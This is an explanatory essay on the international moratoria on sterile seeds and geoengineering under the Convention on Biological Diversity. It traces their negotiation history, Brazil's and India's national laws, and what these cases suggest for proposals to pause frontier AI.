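# What the International Moratoria on Sterile Seeds and Geoengineering Show about Pausing Frontier AI

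## What is an international moratorium, and why compare these two with an AI pause?

Governments have twice used the UN Convention on Biological Diversity to hold back a technology before it was widely used. In 2000 they recommended against approving seeds engineered to be sterile, and in 2010 they called for no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity. Since 2023 scientists, campaigners, politicians and, more recently, AI companies have asked for some kind of limit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some want an outright pause.

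A moratorium is an agreement to refrain from an activity until stated conditions are met or the parties lift the agreement. Neither Convention text contains the word, and neither clearly binds anyone, but campaigners and many lawyers treat both as "de facto moratoria". Both still stand, no company sells sterile-seed technology, and no government has tried to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It is hard to tell how much of that restraint the two texts produced, but the answer matters a good deal for anyone who offers them as a precedent for AI.

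### The three technologies

Genetic use restriction technologies (GURTs) are engineered genetic switches that let a seed company control what a plant does after the sale. In the variety-specific kind, the crop grows normally, but seed saved from it will not germinate. In the trait-specific kind, saved seed stays fertile, but an added trait, such as pest resistance, works only if the grower buys a chemical that turns it on. Campaigners named the variety-specific kind "Terminator" seed because farmers who replant their own seed would have to buy new seed every season.

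Geoengineering is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, either by reflecting sunlight or by removing carbon from the air. The working definition used by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, given in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, covers both but excludes capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the atmosphere. The most discussed method is spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger put the direct cost of this method at 1 to 10 billion dollars a year and the global benefit at roughly 1 to 10 trillion a year by mid-century.

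Unlike sterile seeds and geoengineering, frontier AI is already in daily use. The models write text and software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Developers train them with very large amounts of compute, the calculation that specialised chips perform. People who want a pause mostly fear future AI. One fear is superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Another is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

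### The Convention and its decisions

The Convention on Biological Diversity opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro on 5 June 1992 and entered into force the next year. It aims to conserve biological diversity, use it sustainably, and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. ICLRC's *How to COP* (2024), a guide from a Russian legal research centre, counts 195 countries and the European Union as members. The United States signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it, so it is not a member.

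The members act through a Conference of the Parties, or COP. The standard definition, from a UN body of legal experts called the International Law Commission, is "a meeting of parties to a treaty" to review or implement it (Rioseco, 2023, *Conferences of the parties beyond international environmental law*). Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Rules of Procedure*, the COP holds an ordinary meeting every two years unless it changes the interval, and can take decisions only when two thirds of the parties are present. States outside the Convention may attend as observers but may not vote.

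In those rules, the paragraph on deciding matters of substance asks the parties to seek consensus and allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort. But that paragraph is in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. Without an agreed voting rule, the COP decides by consensus, and this affects both moratoria. The president puts forward a text and declares it adopted if no party formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can negotiate weaker verbs and then let it pass by staying silent. Consensus also allows any government that wants to keep a moratorium to block a text that would lift it.

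A COP decision takes effect when the meeting adopts it, without a vote in any parliament. Each state has to consent to a treaty article, usually by ratification, and a state that then breaks it breaches international law. Most lawyers hold that a COP decision creates no such duty unless the treaty gives the COP power to bind. How much legal weight other COP decisions carry is disputed, but they can count as evidence of how the parties interpret their treaty. National law applies directly to companies and laboratories, through licences, fines and courts. A COP decision usually stops a field trial only if a national authority acts on it by refusing permission.

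The parties justified both texts by the precautionary approach, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. The Convention's preamble contains a version of it. Taken strictly, the rule only removes an excuse for inaction and does not require a ban. The parties went further in 2000. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)* records that they cited "the current absence of reliable data" in concluding that governments should not approve field tests until data could justify them. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

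Critics of precaution object that holding back can also cause serious harm. Heninger's case study argues this about sunlight reflection, rating its risks as much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. People who expect AI to speed up medicine can make a similar argument. The precautionary approach does not settle such disputes because it provides no rule for which of two uncertain harms should count as the default.

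### Four things that people call a ban

Press reports and campaign material use "ban" for at least four arrangements, and much confusion about the precedents comes from mixing them.

Scientists or firms can agree among themselves to stop. In the best-known case, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked fellow biologists in 1974 to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until scientists drew up safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. The pause worked in a small field whose members knew one another and depended on the same public funders, but a voluntary pause does not bind newcomers who never agreed to it.

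Both moratoria are non-binding decisions that states adopted. Such a decision gives ministries a reason to say no and campaigners a text to cite.

A binding treaty rule imposes stronger obligations on states. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires them to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If consensus fails, they can tighten the schedule by a qualified majority vote, which also binds the governments that voted against it. The Convention's COP has no comparable power over sterile seeds or geoengineering.

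Lastly, a single country can prohibit something by law. Brazil did so in its biosafety act of 2005, which forbids the use, sale, registration and patenting of GURTs. Within the country, this is the strongest of the four arrangements, but developers can continue their work elsewhere. The arrangements can also build on one another, such as when a legislature writes a non-binding decision into law.

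### Calls for an AI pause since 2023

The current debate began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US campaigning and research organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Prominent AI researchers and thousands of others signed the letter, which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No leading laboratory paused its training in response.

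Later proposals have replaced the six months with conditions. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposed a Halt, a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that this could take decades. They also propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional arrangements needed to carry out a Halt, which states could build now, before they agree on whether to use it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, again from the Future of Life Institute, is narrower. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Of all the AI proposals, this one is most like the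 two Convention texts, because it would stop a named activity until a condition on evidence is met. It also requires public support, which neither Convention text does in that form.

In June 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer, joined in with reservations. The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), is stronger than the article itself. The company had written that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", that rivals would race ahead if only one firm stopped, and that the world should have the option to slow down. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the company as asking laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors. Preparing for a slowdown is closer to the Off Switch than to the Halt.

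The UN General Assembly in September 2026 brought a cluster of proposals within days of one another:

- On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, common standards, and talks on an international institution that could convene states when AI passes set capability thresholds. They did not ask for a halt, and neither the United States nor China was among the signatories.
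- On 23 September Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. The same day, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported, US lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. That would be a national prohibition with no exit condition, so not a moratorium at all.
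- On 24 September the Future of Life Institute's president, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement".

Aguirre also noted that President Trump, speaking at the Assembly that week, rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The United States stayed outside the Convention and is home to several of the leading AI developers, which is a problem for anyone hoping to repeat the Convention's approach with AI.

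Two texts from November stop short of calling for a pause. The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed three areas of consensus: a clear regulatory framework, quick results on matters such as incident reporting and verification, and rigorous evaluation standards. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they want laboratories to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each step up. The limits would therefore rise over time. As with a moratorium, developers would have to show that they had met some condition before continuing, but work would not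 have to stop first.

### Arguing from past restraint

The usual reply to all these proposals is that nobody can stop a technology that pays. Two bodies of work answer it with history.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected technologies that states or inventors delayed, dropped or never built, often when people at the time thought them inevitable. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, a case directly relevant to texts with no legal force. Maas cautions that past restraint came more easily where a technology took long to build, earned no money during development and belonged to a single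 institution, and that AI has these features weakly or not at all.

AI Impacts runs a project on "resisted technological temptations", cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. Geoengineering is one of them, and Heninger inferred from it that human-level AI could be feasible and still remain unbuilt. However, Heninger attributes the restraint on geoengineering to climate scientists, whose opposition keeps funding away, and to environmental groups that fight particular experiments. Heninger describes the relevant international law as a "hodgepodge" of treaties made for other purposes. This account is consistent with the 2010 decision having had no effect.

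Neither body of work gives a success rate, and the two moratoria cannot give one either. Suppose, generously, that both succeeded and were a random draw from all attempts to hold back a technology by international decision. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of drawing two successes would be *p*², which is above 5 percent for any *p* above about 0.22. By the usual statistical standard, two successes out of two are therefore compatible with such attempts failing more than three times in four.

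These two cases are not a random sample. They come to mind because the texts lasted and people still argue over them, while a moratorium that collapsed after two years may have left little trace. Maas thinks memory also distorts in the other direction, because conspicuous failures of arms control stay famous while machines that were never built are mostly forgotten. Nobody has the full list of cases that would show which distortion is larger. The two cases also provide somewhat less evidence than two independent ones would, because the same conference adopted both, by the same procedure and on the same precautionary reasoning. They are better suited to showing in detail how states came to agree on such a text, what they left out of it, and what happened when somebody tested it.

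## How did governments come to hold back sterile seeds, and why did the decision survive?

On 3 March 1998 the US patent office granted patent 5,723,765 jointly to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the Delta and Pine Land Company, a cotton-seed firm in Mississippi. Less than twenty-seven months later, the parties to the Convention recommended against approving any product that used this invention or others like it. At the time, no company was close to selling such a seed, and the design existed mostly on paper.

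### How the patented switch works

A company that wants to sell sterile seed must first multiply the seed over several generations, and the farmer's crop must then grow normally. The sterility therefore can't take effect until the grain on the farmer's plants is ripening. The patent, *Control of plant gene expression* (Oliver, Quisenberry and colleagues, 1998), describes a way to delay it using three added pieces of DNA.

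The first piece joins a toxin gene to a promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls when and where a gene works. This promoter is active only late in the embryo's development, when the seed is almost complete. For cotton, the inventors proposed a toxin that stops cells from making proteins. On its own, this piece would kill the plant's seed in every generation, so the company could not breed from it. The inventors therefore placed a blocking sequence between the promoter and the toxin gene to keep the gene off.

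The second piece is a gene for a recombinase, an enzyme that recognises short marker sequences on either side of the block and cuts out the DNA between them. The third is a gene for a repressor, a protein that binds to the recombinase gene's promoter and prevents the plant from making the enzyme.

The Convention's secretariat commissioned an assessment of the invention from five specialists, led by the molecular biologist Richard Jefferson. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Consequences of the Use of the New Technology* (1999), they followed the seed from the breeding station to the field:

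1. At the breeding station, the repressor keeps the recombinase gene off. The block stays in place, the plant makes no toxin, and the company can breed from the seed and multiply it.
2. Before sale, the company treats the mature seed with a chemical. In the patent's example this is the antibiotic tetracycline, which binds to the repressor and makes it fall off the DNA.
3. The seed now makes recombinase, which cuts out the block and joins the promoter directly to the toxin gene. The embryo survives because it has already finished developing and the promoter is inactive.
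4. The farmer sows the seed, and it grows into a normal crop.
5. As the new grain ripens, the promoter becomes active and the toxin kills the embryos. The farmer harvests grain that looks normal but will not germinate.

The cut is permanent, so one treatment is enough. In one version, the inventors used the repressor's own gene as the blocking sequence. When the recombinase cuts out the block, it removes that gene, and the plant cannot switch the recombinase off again. The inventors also claimed the same switch for other genes, such as those for insect or drought resistance.

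Jefferson and the other specialists doubted that this version would work well enough to sell. Genetic engineers could not choose where in the plant's chromosomes the new DNA would land, and plants often silenced added genes for reasons biologists only partly understood. None of the published chemical triggers was suitable for farm use. The best-known recombinases cut only about 90 to 95 percent of their targets in some plants.

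A leak of that size would defeat the purpose. If 5 percent of the treated seeds kept their block, the plants that grew from them would bear fertile grain, and roughly 5 percent of the farmer's harvest would germinate. A farmer who sowed saved grain on a small plot at twenty times the usual rate would get a full stand of plants. Because nobody had treated that grain with the chemical, everything harvested from the plot would be fertile in a self-pollinating crop such as wheat, and the farmer would have ordinary seed again after a single season.

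The specialists expected no commercial product for at least five years, but they did expect better designs, including one in which seeds would be sterile by default and germinate only if treated with a chemical. They therefore advised governments to judge the whole class of technologies rather than a single patent.

### The campaign against "Terminator"

The USDA had developed the invention with Delta and Pine Land under a research agreement. It promoted the invention as the "Technology Protection System" and as a discovery that would encourage crop improvement. The commercial reasoning came from hybrid maize. Replanted hybrid grain yields much less, so farmers buy new seed every year, and seed companies can count on recovering their breeding costs. Wheat, rice, soybean and cotton breed true, or nearly so, so farmers can replant them. Sterility would give companies the same advantage in these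 crops.

Jefferson and the other specialists accepted that this explained the companies' motives, but they wanted far more evidence that the extra investment would reach poor farmers. They also pointed out that farmers can still breed from hybrid grain, but not from seed with a dead embryo.

ETC Group's *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998) came out 26 days after the patent. The group, then called Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), campaigned from Canada for farmers' control over seed and became ETC Group in 2001. Martha Crouch's *How the Terminator Terminates* (1998), an explainer from the US non-profit Edmonds Institute, credits RAFI with the name "Terminator". The name let campaigners make the case against the invention without explaining promoters or recombinases. They later called the trait-specific kind "Traitor" technology.

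The Convention took up the matter at COP4 in Bratislava in May 1998, only two months after the patent. According to the text ETC Group (1998) published, the parties asked their scientific advisory body to assess the consequences of the technology, citing the patent by number. They also urged governments and companies to consider the precautionary approach in the meantime.

The public crop-breeding centres refused the technology next. On 30 October 1998 the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, which supports a network of centres that breed crops for poor farmers in developing countries, decided that the centres would not use any genetic system designed to prevent germination in their breeding material. It was concerned that the trait might spread through pollen and that traders might sell or exchange seed that would not germinate. It also noted that poor farmers depend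 on saved seed, and that farmers who select and cross their own plants help to maintain genetic diversity. The centres gave up little, since they had no seed sales to protect. But the decision meant that public breeders would not be customers for the technology, and it gave critics the support of respected crop scientists.

Developing countries also took the issue to the UN General Assembly that autumn. The resulting resolution called on governments to study and monitor new technologies that might harm biodiversity and affect farmers, but it did not name sterile seed or ask anyone to stop.

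Monsanto, the largest target of the campaign, was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land and facing a European backlash against genetically modified food. According to a news report reproduced by IATP, a US farm-policy institute, the company's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, invited Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, to address the board as part of an effort to consult more widely. On 4 October 1999, Shapiro told Conway that Monsanto was making "a public commitment not to commercialize sterile seed technologies" (Shapiro, *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, 1999). He attributed the decision to advice from Conway, other experts and the farmers who bought Monsanto's seed.

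The pledge covered one company and one kind of GURT. In ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999), RAFI objected that Monsanto would continue related work on controlling traits. Delta and Pine Land had made no such promise, and Monsanto's planned purchase of the company fell through two months later.

### Montreal, June 1999: a middle position

Before the Convention's scientific advisory body met, the secretariat invited governments to submit views on the technology's consequences. None did, so it commissioned the paper from Jefferson and the other specialists. Reviewers from five regions commented on the draft, as did the seed trade and farmers' organisations.

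The specialists thought that most of the harm to biodiversity would be indirect. If sterile varieties came to dominate the market, small farmers would have less chance to cross improved crops with local ones, a practice that adds to genetic diversity. They thought the greatest risk to food security was dependence on a few suppliers whose deliveries a war or a natural disaster might interrupt. They also warned against challenging the patent, because cancelling it without restricting the technology's use would let any company copy the invention and could spread it.

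The draft recommendation that the secretariat attached to the paper asked for studies, discussion and better national rules, but did not ask governments to withhold approval. The delegates added that request in the week of 21 June 1999.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent service that covers UN environmental talks, describes the bargaining in its *Summary report, 21–30 June 1999* (1999). Norway and several other countries wanted an international moratorium on field tests and commercial use. India, Ecuador and Côte d'Ivoire were among them, according to ETC Group (1999). The United States, attending as an observer, asked for further study and argued, with Australia, that a scientific body should not call for a moratorium. Canada proposed that governments should not approve the technology until scientists had assessed it further. Germany proposed keeping it out of the field until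 developers had shown that it was viable.

The final text followed the Canadian and German line. The advisory body recommended that governments not approve field tests or sales until certain scientific conditions were met, and it recognised that any country could declare its own moratorium. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *SBSTTA 4 Recommendation IV/5*, the delegates explained that they were cautious because no one had yet released such a plant, even in a research trial, so there was no information to judge it by. They noted that sterile seed and trait-specific switches could have significantly different effects, but they held back both.

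According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 25 June 1999* (1999), New Zealand wanted the last session to limit the passage on national moratoria to "uncontained" field testing, so that trials under containment could continue. Norway, Mexico, the Philippines, India and others refused to reopen the text, and New Zealand settled for a reservation in the meeting report. Australia also had an objection recorded, arguing that food security and other social questions lay outside a scientific body's remit. The US delegation said it could not associate itself with "any implicit call for a moratorium".

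In June 1999 the text's American critics feared that it was a moratorium, but the campaign group RAFI read the same document and protested that the meeting had failed to call for one. RAFI warned that this failure would open the way to field tests and sales. The headline of Nijar's article, published by Third World Network, blamed Washington: *US thwarts moratorium on terminator technology*.

### Nairobi, May 2000

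Campaigners went to COP5 to turn the recommendation into a ban. ETC Group's *Terminator on Trial* counted at least seven new sterile-seed patents in 1999 and presented a ban as the "litmus test" for the Convention's precautionary principle. Kenya, the Philippines, India, Tanzania and Malawi called for a ban, according to ETC Group's *Despite Mounting Opposition from Southern nations, delegates at the Biodiversity Convention fail* (2000). Oh and Lim's *UN biodiversity meet fails to address key outstanding issues* quotes the African Group's communiqué, which called for an immediate ban on Terminator technology in national territories and described the technology as "intolerable politically, economically and ethically".

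The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–26 May 2000* (2000) records that New Zealand again asked for a distinction that would permit testing in containment. The working group passed the matter to a smaller drafting group under Elżbieta Martyniuk of Poland and accepted the result on 25 May. The full conference adopted it the next day.

The parties changed little in the advisory body's 1999 text. Paragraph 23, the seed moratorium, repeated its wording. They added that the Convention should consider GURTs in every part of its work on farm biodiversity and that COP6 should receive a report. *Sprouting Up* (2000), by GRAIN, a campaign organisation that had people in Nairobi, noted that both supporters and opponents of the technology had been expected to seek changes, but that these "did not materialise".

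The consensus rule explains much of this. Australia and New Zealand, which had already placed reservations on a weaker text, could block a ban, and the African Group and India could block any further weakening. The 1999 wording was the only version that delegations on both sides had already let through. Other business may also have helped. The parties had finished the Cartagena Protocol, a binding treaty on trade in living genetically modified organisms, only in January, and ministers spent their part of the Nairobi meeting signing it. GRAIN also observed that few governments from the South could match the delegations of ten to twenty people that rich countries sent.

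Campaigners called the outcome a failure. Silvia Ribeiro of RAFI granted that the decision drew attention to possible harms, but said that "the wording should have been stronger". Another representative of the group gave Oh and Lim a more basic objection, that no further studies would "make the suicide seeds less suicidal". RAFI objected to the seeds' purpose, which was to stop farmers from replanting, and no experiment could change that. But the decision held the seeds back only until scientists had better data, so good enough data could lead to their release. The governments that relied on the precautionary approach argued instead that nobody yet knew enough. Both positions supported holding the seeds back as long as the data did not exist.

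Opinion of the text began to shift within months. In June 2000, GRAIN called its wording "relatively strong". Later that year, *Convention on Biological Diversity, CoP V* (Entwistle, 2000), published in a conservation journal, reported that the parties had called for a moratorium on commercial use and field trials. By 2006 campaigners routinely called the decision a moratorium, because they now needed something to defend.

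### Reports and postponements, 2002 to 2005

At COP6, held in The Hague in April 2002, the parties adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Decision COP VI/5*, which reaffirmed paragraph 23 and set up an expert group on how GURTs might affect small farmers and indigenous communities. The group had to include people from those communities. Delegates received its findings, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group Meeting* (2003), in September 2003.

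The Convention on Biological Diversity's advisory body was due to discuss the report that November and then advise COP7, but it postponed the discussion. Its official text recorded that a number of parties considered the matter urgent, but that the agenda was too broad to deal with it. ETC Group's *Terminator Technology Debate Hijacked in Montreal* (2003) blamed Canada, New Zealand, Argentina and Brazil for criticizing the report and insisting on the postponement. Both explanations could be true, since a crowded agenda gives delegations a convenient reason to drop an item they don't want to discuss. Yet two years later, Brazil had one of the strictest laws against the technology in the world.

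The expert report came back to the advisory body in Bangkok in February 2005. Around the time of the meeting, ETC Group published what it described as leaked instructions for the Canadian delegation to press for wording that would permit field tests and commercial use, and to block consensus on any other outcome. The instructions are known through the leak, so it is hard to be sure how far Canada meant to go, but it did not get that wording. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Advice on the report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group* states that the advisers could not agree on the report. They sent their comments to COP8 and to a working group due to meet before it.

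### Granada, January 2006: "case by case"

That working group deals with Article 8(j), the part of the Convention on the knowledge and practices of indigenous and local communities. It met in Granada, Spain, from 23 to 27 January 2006. Most of what is known about the bargaining comes from Third World Network, a Malaysia-based organisation that describes the positions of individual delegations in unusual detail. The organisation opposes the technology, so its claims about the other side's motives need some caution.

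According to Third World Network's *Update on the Granada Meeting* (2006), Australia first wanted to delete the reference to the precautionary approach from the preamble. The Philippines, the European Union and Norway refused. Australia dropped the demand in exchange for a paragraph inviting governments to promote further research on GURTs, "including on a case by case risk assessment basis". Campaigners reported that a US official sat beside the Australian negotiator and gave advice throughout.

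Australia also wanted the group to "note" or "recall" the decision of 2000 rather than "reaffirm" it. Canada and New Zealand supported the change, but the majority kept "reaffirms". Canada gave way after the Philippine delegate reminded its negotiator that they had both agreed, at an earlier meeting in Bangkok, to review whether the decision was still valid, and such a review needed a clear answer.

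"Case by case" alarmed campaigners because paragraph 23 holds back GURTs as a class. If governments assessed each product separately, a national regulator could find one sterile cotton variety acceptable and approve a trial without waiting for anyone else. Read literally, the Granada paragraph did not go that far, because it was about research and was subject to the precautionary approach. The advisory body had also used the phrase before, calling for studies "on a case-by-case basis" in the preamble to its 1999 recommendation. But by 2006 several governments wanted field trials, and they could have cited the new paragraph as permission.

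The European Union tried to limit the damage with a footnote that tied the assessments to "different variations within different categories" of GURTs. The Philippines asked what this meant, and Australia answered that it was meant to make things quite clear. Norway expressed grave concern but accepted the footnote.

Third World Network's *CBD's Terminator Technology moratorium reaffirmed, but weakened* (2006) reports that, outside the meeting, ETC Group accused Australia, New Zealand and Canada of betraying indigenous peoples and undermining "the existing moratorium". ETC Group had condemned the text of that moratorium as a failure in 2000. It still wanted a ban in 2006, but the alternative to paragraph 23 was now approval country by country, whereas in 2000 it had been something stronger.

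### Could sterility keep engineered genes from spreading?

Supporters of the technology had one argument that did not depend on company profits, which was that it could keep engineered crops and their genes from spreading. Pollen can carry the genes to neighbouring fields and wild relatives, and spilled seed can sprout where nobody wants it. Oliver and colleagues had mentioned accidental reseeding and the escape of crops as problems their invention could prevent. If pollen from a crop grown from treated seed fertilises a neighbour's plant, the resulting seed carries the active toxin gene and dies, so the engineered gene spreads no further.

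Jefferson and the other specialists thought this argument "could have substantial merit" if trials in glasshouses and fields supported it. In 2000 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked for assessments of sterile seed as a way to limit gene flow. The case was strongest for crops engineered to produce drugs or industrial chemicals, which nobody should eat. *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies Reviewed* (2007), a summary from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, attributed continuing interest in such methods to the wish to grow these products in plants. Companies made a similar case for engineered trees at COP8.

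One of the two main objections was that containment requires a switch that almost never fails. Where the recombinase misses 5 to 10 percent of its targets, the plants that escape are fully fertile and can spread their genes as readily as any others. The same failure would let a farmer recover fertile seed, but it could do much more harm in a crop that produces a drug. Before COP8, the Federation of German Scientists argued in a briefing that EcoNexus hosts that nobody had shown a complete system working reliably or proved that it would stop gene flow. The federation saw no reason to consider field trials or case-by-case assessment until peer-reviewed greenhouse results did so.

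The other objection was that the toxin gene, when it works as intended, kills some of the seed in neighbouring fields. Few seeds would die in wheat and rice, which cross with other plants well under one time in a hundred. Oilseed rape crosses readily, so a farmer who saved its seed could lose noticeably more. The secretariat's 1999 paper had already raised the question of compensation.

Developers could answer the first objection only with evidence, which the moratorium made harder to gather. Realistic data on gene flow come from field tests, but paragraph 23 asks governments not to approve any field test until scientific data justify it. The federation's request for greenhouse results offered a way around this problem, because greenhouse experiments need no field approval. New Zealand repeatedly tried to exempt contained trials, partly to address the same problem, but without an explicit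 exemption the parties never agreed how much greenhouse evidence would be enough.

### Curitiba, March 2006

COP8 opened in Curitiba, Brazil, with small farmers demonstrating outside. Australia, Canada and New Zealand supported case-by-case field trials, according to Ogodo and Sawahel (2006), in *Working group of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity rejects proposal*. The working group rejected the proposal on 24 March. Hartmut Meyer of GENET, a European campaign network, reported in *COP8 keeps de facto moratorium on Terminator* (2006) that delegates had thrown out the Granada text "in total" and gone back to the scientific advisory body's draft, which explicitly reaffirmed the decision of 2000. Canada and New Zealand tried several more times to upset the agreement before the conference ended on 31 March but failed, according to the World Rainforest Movement's *UN Convention on Biological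 Diversity*.

Companies' use of the containment argument for trees backfired by giving the campaigns against sterile seed and engineered trees a reason to work together. COP8 also recommended a precautionary approach to engineered trees.

If COP8 had reached no agreement on GURTs, the 2000 decision would have remained in place, so only the moratorium's opponents needed a new agreement. In Granada, Australia had been able to use the precautionary approach as a bargaining chip because delegates were drafting a new recommendation and wanted to finish it. In Curitiba, delegates had another draft available, and the majority chose it. The paragraph's wording also meant that opponents had to persuade other governments that the missing data now existed, and the most prominent scientific briefing on the subject argued the opposite.

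The commercial stakes were also low. Monsanto and Syngenta had both publicly pledged not to develop sterile seed, although ETC Group reported that both companies lobbied in Granada. Delta and Pine Land was still working on the technology, but few governments had a domestic industry ready to sell it. Canada, Australia and New Zealand wanted to keep the technology available for the future, while many of their opponents believed they were protecting farmers' existing livelihoods. That difference probably made the three countries less willing to strain diplomatic relations over the issue, though nothing in the record of the talks proves it.

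### India and Brazil write it into law

In Granada the delegates of India and Brazil both referred to national laws against genetic seed sterilisation. The two laws work differently.

India acted through the Protection of Plant Varieties and Farmers' Rights Act of 2001, which gives breeders exclusive rights over new varieties they register. Section 18 requires every applicant to swear that the variety contains no gene or gene sequence involving terminator technology. Section 29(3) bars registration of any variety that involves a technology harmful to the life or health of people, animals or plants, and an explanatory note places genetic use restriction technologies (GURTs) and terminator technology in that category.

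The Act therefore denies breeders a legal right, which is close to the approach Jefferson and the other specialists had warned about. A company has less need of exclusive rights to a sterile seed, because others cannot reproduce it. The registration clause would be a weak barrier on its own, but an engineered seed also needs clearance under India's separate environmental rules before release, and the authorities can refuse that clearance.

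In March 2005, a year before it hosted COP8, Brazil passed a biosafety law, Law 11.105, that is much stricter on sterile seeds than paragraph 23. Article 6 bans the technology, including its licensing, and Article 28 makes breaking the ban a crime punishable by two to five years in prison and a fine. The law defines the technology more narrowly than the Convention does. Its definition covers engineering plants to produce sterile reproductive structures and using external chemicals to turn fertility genes on or off. It therefore may not cover trait-specific switches, such as one that controls only pest resistance and leaves the seed fertile.

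The law also sets no condition under which the ban would end. Under paragraph 23, good enough data would in principle allow the technology, while in Brazil only Congress can do so. Bill 268 of 2007 proposed exceptions for certain plants, including ones engineered to produce medicines, which brought the containment argument into domestic politics. In late 2013, a committee of the lower house prepared to consider the bill but took it off the agenda after farmers' movements and their allies protested. Another deputy introduced a new bill to relax the ban in 2015. Neither bill had become law by 2025.

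## How did governments come to hold back geoengineering, and have they kept to it in later talks?

In 2007 Planktos, a California company, planned to spread up to 100 tonnes of iron over about 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific west of the Galápagos Islands. It meant to sell carbon credits for the carbon dioxide the sea would absorb. Planktos already had a ship and, unlike the developers of sterile seeds, was nearly ready to start.

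### Iron in the Pacific

In roughly a third of the open ocean, plankton have most of the nutrients they need but too little iron. Adding iron makes them multiply and absorb carbon dioxide. Other organisms eat most of the plankton, and that carbon soon returns to the air, but some sinks in dead cells and droppings, and the part that reaches the deep sea can stay there for centuries. Researchers had tested the idea at sea about a dozen times since 1993. The iron reliably produced a plankton bloom, but they could not confidently estimate how much carbon had reached the deep sea, so nobody could tell how much a carbon credit from the ocean was worth.

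Critics also worried about side effects. Decaying blooms use up oxygen and can release nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. Plankton that consume the other nutrients in one place leave less for marine life downstream.

Planktos also showed how little law applied on the high seas. When the US Environmental Protection Agency warned the company that it might need a permit under US ocean-dumping law, Planktos replied that it would use a ship that did not fly the US flag. Climos, in San Francisco, also wanted to fertilize the ocean with iron, and the Ocean Nourishment Corporation, in Sydney, proposed adding urea to the Sulu Sea in the Philippines.

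The members of the London Convention, the 1972 treaty on dumping waste at sea, were the first governments to respond. The treaty's scientific advisers issued a statement of concern in June 2007, and that November the member states declared that current knowledge did not justify large-scale fertilization. Planktos ran short of money and gave up its plan in February 2008, blaming a campaign by opponents of carbon offsets.

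The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met for COP9 in Bonn three months later. In decision IX/16 C they asked governments to ensure that no ocean fertilization took place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global, transparent and effective mechanism to control it. They exempted small scientific studies in coastal waters but ruled out selling carbon offsets from them. Germany's environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, called the result a de facto moratorium.

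Within weeks, an expert group at UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission objected that limiting the exemption to coastal waters had no scientific basis. Coastal waters usually receive plenty of iron from the land, so an experiment there reveals little about the iron-poor open ocean, where the companies wanted to work. The delegates had chosen a limit that was easy to police and sounded cautious, but it excluded the experiments most likely to supply the evidence they were asking for.

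### Nagoya, October 2010: from one technique to all of them

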